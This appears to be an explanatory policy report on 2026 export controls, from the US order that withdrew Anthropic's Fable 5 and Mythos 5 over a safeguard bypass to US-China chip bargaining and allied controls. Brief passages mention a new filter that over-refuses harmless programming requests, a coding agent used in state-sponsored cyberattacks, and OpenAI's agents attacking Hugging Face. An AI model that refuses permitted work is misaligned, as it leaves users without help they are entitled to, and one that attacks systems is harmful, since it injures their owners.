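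Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Wider access under discussion with the government |

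Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before Fable 5. That order makes sense because officials could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, while the whole case for releasing Fable 5 to strangers rested on its safeguards.

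On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

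According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to help draft a voluntary industry standard.

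### Is an answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters usually concern named buyers, but this one covered all foreign nationals, which was new.

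Mayer Brown, a law firm writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that models with strong hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the regulation covers particular countries, whereas the letter applied equally to Canadian programmers and Russian intelligence officers.

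It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Of the three possibilities Rozenshtein considers, the model's weights fit the law best. They are information that a company could send abroad, but Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign engineers and almost no customers. Another possibility is the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain other items. An answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify, but the letter named no such items.

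The broadest reading, that access itself is an export, has the least support. BIS had held in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question in detail. For a deemed export, the company must actually reveal ("release") the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

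The essay anticipates that the government could reply that Fable's answers do reveal some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. The analogy is good but imperfect, because Anthropic itself has said that foreign laboratories distil its models. Distillation would be a reason to restrict millions of systematic queries, but it is a poor reason to cut off one engineer in Toronto.

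A court could have settled some of these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also invoked a limit in American sanctions law that protects the free flow of "informational materials".

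Anthropic was not a party to the case, and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, Legion had nothing left to overturn. It voluntarily dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge has ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

### The letter as a safety rule

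If Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality, it could have complied with the export control by cutting off only foreigners. The flaw in Fable 5 would then have remained open to everyone else in the United States, including criminals. The shutdown protected Americans only because the company could not distinguish them from foreign users. A safety rule would treat hackers the same regardless of nationality. It would also not lock out a company's foreign researchers, some of whom, as Rozenshtein points out, the company might need to repair the flaw.

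A developer also has to know in advance what would get a model withdrawn, and Commerce published no such criteria. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for withdrawal, no company could release a new model, because nobody yet knows how to prevent every bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is hard to rebut without a stated threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish one by using a temporary category on the control list to define the technical features that concern it.

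Anthropic has begun drafting a different kind of criterion with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a bypass on how much it lets a user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June 2026 bypass would have scored low on the first measure. Governments would be unwise to let the companies set the pass mark alone, but a shared scale would at least give both sides a common basis for discussion.

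The testing came in the wrong order. Officials had examined Fable 5 before its release, and CEPA writes that the government disabled the model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the improved safeguards only after the ban. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also had no ordinary way to appeal. The letter took effect at once, so the company could only negotiate or sue. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging frontier models and proportionate remedies when one has a problem. An order to repair a flaw within a week would be such a remedy, and the licence requirement available under export law is a clumsy substitute for it.

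It is harder to judge whether the government treated companies equally. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck down that decision in August 2026, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that an appeals panel has let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models. Neither ruling shows that the export letter was a punishment. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that June, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although OpenAI did so at the government's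 request and not under a legal order like Anthropic's.

The letter's main advantage was speed. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks claimed, waiting for Congress to write a safety law would have taken too long. That is a reason to give some agency a time-limited emergency power and require it to publish its reasons for using it. Anthropic itself had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

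### Models that another government can switch off

British, French and Japanese users lost access to the two models along with everyone else, and their governments had no say. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published in August 2026 without peer review, examines what this means for countries with no frontier developer of their own.

In their view, the episode showed that the American government can withdraw a model by administrative order, without notice, and that customers will usually have no claim under their contracts. They note that the government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies. They think it will probably withdraw models again, since other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. France's president warned that European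 governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the phrase and argues against reading the order as a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But the motive makes little difference to a hospital in Lyon whose software stops working.

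Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about defence against hackers. Frontier models help find and repair weaknesses in software, but attackers can use them too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Attackers can keep using open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts despite export controls, so an ally could lose its best defensive tools while its enemies could still use good models to attack it.

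The danger is still mostly in the future. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic failings such as unpatched systems and stolen passwords explain most successful break-ins, and that much of the evidence on AI-run attacks comes from one company. Only two models became unavailable in June, for less than three weeks, and customers could use slightly older ones. A longer ban on every model from the leading American developers would be much harder to cope with.

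Few countries can solve the problem by building their own frontier AI. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for it, and the cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Britain has strong researchers and an expanding public computing programme, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

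As a cheaper form of insurance, the paper recommends that important organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve, with the weights stored in their own country and enough hardware to run them. This would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions.

The reserve has its own weaknesses. Chinese companies now make many of the best open models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips. Washington has considered restricting Chinese open models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. If allies do adopt Chinese models, an American export control will have helped China's AI companies win customers.

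Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, which was enough to make Europe build Galileo despite decades of alliance. To avoid a similar scramble over AI, they want allied governments to negotiate standing assurances from Washington, including published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. The June 2026 exemption followed no such agreement. It restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when its foreign partners could regain access.

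## Can the controls be traded for an agreement with China?

US officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation with China. Yet in November 2025 the United States suspended one of its controls in return for China suspending some of its own, and it has let American companies sell China certain restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue. Neither arrangement included a Chinese commitment on AI safety. The two governments have since begun talking about the dangers of AI, but nothing they have published links those talks to chips.

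### Paying for a licence

Bargaining over AI chips began with the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for export, which had needed a licence since April 2025. In July the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD, which had a similar export chip called the MI308, agreed to give the US government 15 percent of what they earned from selling these chips in China. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that in December AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped them.

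A payment does not make a chip less useful to an army. If officials thought the H20 was dangerous, 15 percent of the revenue was no reason to allow it, and if they thought it was harmless, they had no security reason to require a licence. They may have judged the risk small and taken the money as well, but that is hard to explain to a foreign government that has to refuse sales and gets nothing in return.

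In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the conditions in January 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that by late February Nvidia held a licence that required an inspection in the United States and a 25 percent duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge this duty on imports because the chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for inspection.

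David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defended the sales by arguing that they discourage Chinese companies from working harder to catch up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Nvidia δεν έχει πωλήσει ακόμα τα τσιπ N200 στην Κίνα*. If he is right, the sales serve American interests, and Beijing has no reason to offer a concession for the chips and a reason to refuse them.

For months, hardly any H200s reached China. In late February 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold none to Chinese customers. By July the United States had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, still called exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received their first deliveries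 in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders". None of these officials gave a total.

Even the full allowance for both companies, 200,000 H200s, would add only about 7 percent to ChinaTalk's middle estimate of China's compute, with each H200 counted as one H100-equivalent.

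Beijing seems to have been a bigger obstacle to the H200 sales than American officials were. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. By November 2025 Beijing had banned China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), and it later approved H200 imports case by case. It was also supporting Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which stood to lose customers to Nvidia.

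Permission to buy H200s is therefore a weak bargaining tool. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B300, might be worth more to Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States could sell them to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chips would be about 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast as today's by then. Selling Blackwell chips on that schedule would revive the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

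### Rare earths for subsidiaries

China has its own export controls on materials that other countries find hard to replace. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for American restrictions on chip technology. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China added controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics.

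The rules China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further, covering more metals and the equipment for refining them. O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025) explains that the rules would also have required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission before re-exporting from a third country any goods made with Chinese materials. Tom's Hardware puts the threshold at 0.1 percent of the item's value, so a dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths could have brought a thousand-dollar machine under Chinese law. The American de minimis rule works the same way, but its usual threshold is 25 percent.

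Ten days before China's announcement, BIS had issued its affiliates rule, which extended its lists to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Before the rule, a listed company could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS adds the owners' stakes together. In an example from the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the rule covers a company because one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

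On 26 October Bessent said the United States would not change its export controls on China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China reach tentative trade deal at Asia summit* (2025). Four days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea. Bessent then said the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for the suspension of the rare-earth licensing regime".

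NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit. A Breakdown* (2025) shows that the two governments described the deal differently from the start. The White House said China would also issue general licences that in effect removed its older controls, including those of April 2025, but China mentioned only the October measures. Nearly a year later, the White House was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is discouraging for a safety agreement, which would be harder to verify than shipments of metal that customs officers can weigh, because few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI laboratory.

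Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended them. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that Bessent announced in September that the truce would last two more months. BIS then kept the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and China did the same with its October 2025 controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for its extension, though the date matched the truce. China also extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January. It still requires licences for these minerals and forbids sales to American military users.

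The swap shows that the two governments can trade one control for another, but the controls they traded were new. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks, and China had announced its rules only a month earlier. The American limits on chips and chipmaking equipment did not change. An exchange like this also gives both governments a reason to write new controls, since they can later give them up without losing much. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* suggests that the affiliates rule may continue to serve as "a negotiating instrument".

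The United States did give something up when it suspended the rule. BIS had written it to stop listed companies from trading through subsidiaries, and they can do so again while it is suspended. Someone who cared only about safety would have wanted to keep this rule more than most others, because keeping chips from any dangerous buyer depends on knowing who the buyer is.

The United States has also bargained by delaying controls, outside any agreement. AsiaOne reports that the administration had delayed additions to the Entity List, and that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the controls "a bargaining chip". The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Trump's courtship of Xi, and advisers wary of economic conflict with Beijing, slowed the November 2026 rule on remote access for months.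 American officials may sincerely refuse to negotiate over the controls in meetings but still time them around the next summit.

### Talks about the dangers of AI

Bessent also led the American side of the safety talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. After the visit, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed both.

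The White House did not define "incident." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For instance, the announced terms do not specify whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters he did not want to open up American AI to China, because the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Epoch AI and CAISI had measured the lead at seven or eight months.

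On 10 November Bessent gave a speech about the next round, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad. Bessent had pushed for tougher action for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a less restrictive approach, and Bessent won only hours before he left for Asia. Bessent was therefore both in charge of talking to China about safety and one of the main supporters of tighter chip controls.

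Bessent does not see a conflict between the two roles. After the trip he said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. If the lead is a safety measure, giving up some of it for a safety agreement makes little sense. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, interprets Bessent's position as prioritising work with Beijing on AI risks, but not at the expense of chip limits.

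China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule, but the summit went ahead, and Xi and Trump met on 19 November. In its account, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI and an "action plan" for relations in general. It also reported Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but did not mention chips. The new control did not stop the two leaders from talking about AI, though one summit is limited evidence of how controls affect talks. Earlier talks on AI had produced few tangible results even without a dispute over a new rule.

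Bessent said on television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

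The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions", and in the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Officials usually settle such differences when they write an agreement down.

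| Subject | Published in writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule and rare earths | Both sides' suspensions run until 10 January 2027 | |
| AI risks | A regular dialogue | Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods |
| AI incidents | A communication channel, with no definition of an incident | |
| Military AI | Xi's general call to keep AI under human control | Bessent said that no major military operation should begin without a human involved |
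| AI chips | No mention in China's account of the Shenzhen summit | Trump suggested selling Blackwell chips in two or three years |

### Chips for safety promises

A more ambitious deal would give China access to better chips in exchange for safety commitments that the United States could check. China might agree, for example, to test every frontier model before release and let outside inspectors confirm the results.

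China has a reason to want a deal that eases the controls. Remler calls them "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" and expects Chinese officials to bring them up whatever the Americans say. But the controls give Beijing a reason to offer something in return only if they can be lifted. China may still make its companies test their models if it thinks careless development would harm China. It is unlikely to accept inspections without getting something in return, though, because they would reveal secrets to a rival.

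How much Beijing would concede depends on what the United States offers. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, and Chatham House argues that the controls are not the best leverage, since Chinese developers have adapted to them. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". If she is right, Washington could offer to add no more controls, which would not require it to deliver any chips. But BIS has built its system by closing one gap after another, so a freeze would leave open every gap that Chinese companies found afterwards.

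Delivering chips carries a different risk, because the United States cannot take them back if China breaks its promise, and chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working whatever BIS does. The affiliates rule was easier to trade in this respect. Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that when BIS first suspended the rule, the licence requirements were due to "snap back" automatically at the end of the one-year suspension.

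Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States agreed to send 100,000 chips every three months for two years, or 800,000 in all. If China broke its promise after the first delivery, it would lose the remaining 700,000 chips. After the seventh it would lose only 100,000, and after the eighth, nothing. Instalments therefore work only while China expects more chips that it wants. Rapid progress in chip design helps, because the United States will usually have a faster chip to withhold.

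Renting out chips is even safer for the supplier because, as Amodei pointed out, it can cut off a customer at once. A deal could let Chinese companies rent computing power in supervised data centres as long as they kept their safety commitments, though Washington has just made such rentals harder.

But relief from the controls is worth less to Beijing if Washington can easily withdraw it. A Chinese company can't plan a two-year training programme around permission that might end in January. Chinese officials also have to consider whether Trump can keep his promises. His party lost both houses of Congress in the 3 November 2026 elections, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promises. An agreement on inspections would probably have to last for many years, but Trump has only two left in office.

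A deal could also fail to make AI safer even if both sides kept it. Selling China better chips would shorten the American lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a shorter lead takes fewer precautions. To make AI safer, the deal would have to reduce the enmity between the two sides by a larger proportion than it reduced the lead, or make laboratories more careful through its safety commitments. Those commitments would require inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory is complying, and the two governments have announced no plans for any.

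A trade would also affect countries outside it. The United States asks allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China because the goods are dangerous in Chinese hands. So far, though, it has traded its controls for money and minerals. A Dutch minister who has told ASML to refuse Chinese orders will find that harder to defend if the United States is collecting 25 percent on H200s sold to China, or suspends a control whenever it runs short of rare earths. Allies might still accept a trade that brought inspections of Chinese laboratories, since that would make them safer too.

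## Why do allied governments not apply the same controls?

An ally that joins an American export control gives up some of its own companies' sales, and its government must decide whether the danger from those exports justifies the loss. No treaty obliges the Netherlands or Japan to copy an American rule. Both countries have controlled exports of advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023, largely because Washington pressed them to, but they still let their companies repair machines in Chinese factories where American companies may not. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give allied governments a deadline to close that gap and extend American law to their companies if the governments missed it.

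### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War the Western allies did apply nearly the same controls. From 1949 they ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had no founding treaty. By the end its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item there had to request an exception, which any other member could veto.

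In practice, the members approved most requests for exceptions, and in the 1970s many of those requests came from the United States itself. They also disagreed about which goods to restrict. In the 1950s, they withheld more goods from China than from the Soviet Union because the United States insisted on it. Britain announced in 1957 that it would end this difference, and most of the others soon did the same. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed Washington to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents regularly waived the penalty.

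A veto also cannot stop a sale that the exporter misreports. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could cut the complicated curves of a quiet submarine propeller, but Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model, so the other members never saw an honest application.

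The sale became public in 1987, and several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed, since its submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

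CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, has 42 member states and is much looser. Members agree on common lists, but each decides alone whether to sell a listed item. They tell one another about certain refusals, and a state that approves a sale another member recently refused is supposed to report the sale but doesn't have to cancel it.

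Members can change the Wassenaar lists only by consensus, and Russia is a founding member. Since 2022, Western governments have therefore needed Russia's agreement to add items that they mainly want to keep from Russia and China. The members also agreed at the outset not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states, which makes it awkward to propose a control on China there.

For chipmaking equipment, the United States turned to deals with small groups of allies. The most important machines come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so agreement among three governments covers most of the market. Three governments can also negotiate faster than the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in private. BIS, the US export-control agency, extended this approach in September 2024, when it dropped licence requirements for exporting certain chipmaking and quantum-computing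 items to countries with equivalent controls.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan never published the understanding they reached in January 2023, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each country promised or whether any of them has broken a promise.

### Common rules, national licences

European Union members have handed trade policy to the EU, so a single 2021 regulation lists the dual-use items that are controlled and sets the rules for licensing their export. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so national officials grant or refuse each licence. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, applies for licences to the Dutch government, while its German suppliers apply to the German government when they export controlled goods outside the EU.

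The EU's common list mostly follows Wassenaar and similar international agreements, so a Russian objection could also keep an item off the EU list. But the regulation lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used that power in 2023. Other member states can require a licence for an item on the Dutch list if they warn the exporter of a security risk, but they don't have to adopt the list. In September 2025 the European Commission added some chipmaking equipment to the common list, although Wassenaar's members had failed to agree on it.

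Only the Dutch government can refuse ASML a licence, so the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, can protest to Washington on the company's behalf but cannot offer to withhold one.

### A game with two suppliers

An ally may decline to join a control even if it shares the American worry about China. Suppose that only the United States and one ally make a certain machine, and that each loses 3 in sales if it restricts exports to China. If both restrict exports, China cannot buy the machine, and the extra security is worth 5 to the United States and 3 to the ally. If only one does, China buys from the other and neither country is safer. An ally that sells while the United States refuses also gains 1 from taking some of the orders the Americans turned down.

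| | Ally controls | Ally sells |
|---|---|---|
| **US controls** | US 2, ally 0 | US −3, ally 1 |
| **US sells** | US 0, ally −3 | US 0, ally 0 |

The ally does better by selling, whether or not the United States does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the United States controls the machine, and 0 instead of −3 if the United States sells. If the United States foresees this, it will sell too, since controlling the machine alone would leave it with −3. Both countries then get 0, although joint control would give the United States 2 and leave the ally no worse off.

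The United States can change the ally's choice with a penalty or a payment. A penalty of 2 for selling alone lowers the ally's payoff from 1 to −1, so the ally prefers joint control, which gives it 0. A payment of 2 for joining raises the ally's payoff from joint control to 2, which is more than the 1 it gets from selling alone.

The two countries together gain 2 either way, but the whole gain goes to the United States under the penalty and to the ally under the payment. A payment of 1.5 would also be enough and leave the United States with 0.5. Two governments could therefore agree that joint control is worthwhile but still disagree about how to achieve it.

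American officials can also try to convince the ally that the danger is greater than it thought. If the ally valued the security at 5, as the United States does, joint control would be worth 2 to it, and it would join without a payment or a threat. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article opposing the act, describes a similar effort during President Trump's first term. ASML had sold a Chinese customer one of its most advanced machines, which contained too little American technology for Washington to block the export. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine. The article treats the episode as a use of American pressure, so the assessment may not be what changed Dutch minds.

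The game includes only one ally, but a real control on chipmaking equipment needs at least two, and each can cite the other's sales to justify its own. The game also treats security as all or nothing, when a partial control may still slow China down. Finally, it covers only one period, but over time China may learn to make the equipment and an ally may remember how Washington treated it.

The game also leaves out China's response. If China punished an ally for joining the control by cutting off materials worth 2, joint control would be worth −2 to the ally. The American penalty would no longer work, because selling and accepting the penalty would be worth −1. Washington would need a penalty of more than 3. China put this kind of pressure on the Netherlands in October 2025. After the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker there, China blocked exports of the company's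 chips, and European carmakers worried about running out.

### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before it had an agreement with its allies, which risked the worst outcome for the United States in the game. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019, but ASML could still sell its deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines there. The best DUV machines use immersion, printing through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with these machines by printing each layer in several passes.

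Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and depositing layers on chips. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's better immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. Neither government named China as the target. Stan (2026) notes in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Dutch criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year and have tightened them several times since.

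One of these changes concerned two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over their export to certain advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own rules to the same models, and ASML told shareholders that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences to export them. Amuse on X cites this as proof that presidents can persuade the Dutch without a new law. But it is also evidence that extraterritorial rules work, because the Dutch acted after the United States had already claimed control.

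In December 2024, BIS extended to more chipmaking equipment the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. It exempted countries with suitable controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan.

Chinese companies used the time between the American and allied rules to buy machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, they accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. The article cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, so over half of them arrived after the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. Those controls covered only some models, and buyers who expected tighter rules had reason to buy early.

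### Who repairs the machines?

Lithography and etching machines need constant servicing, so manufacturers station engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and update the software. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do this work at Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even on models they can no longer sell there.

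Servicing is the largest remaining difference between the American and allied controls. Restricting it may also matter more than banning new sales, since a sales ban leaves China with the machines it already has. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, it adds, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines could stop working altogether within a year.

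ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in ASML's DUV machines, for example, wear out and usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, or Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts.

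Nobody has tried a full servicing ban on this scale, so the estimates of a year or 18 months are informed guesses. They also give little indication of how long the effect would last. A factory might lose much of its output for a year and then recover as its new repair crews gained experience.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Republicans and Democrats introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in both houses of Congress in April 2026. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines and certain tools for etching, for depositing cobalt and for making the vertical connections in stacked chips. It also covers everything that already needs a licence for export to China.

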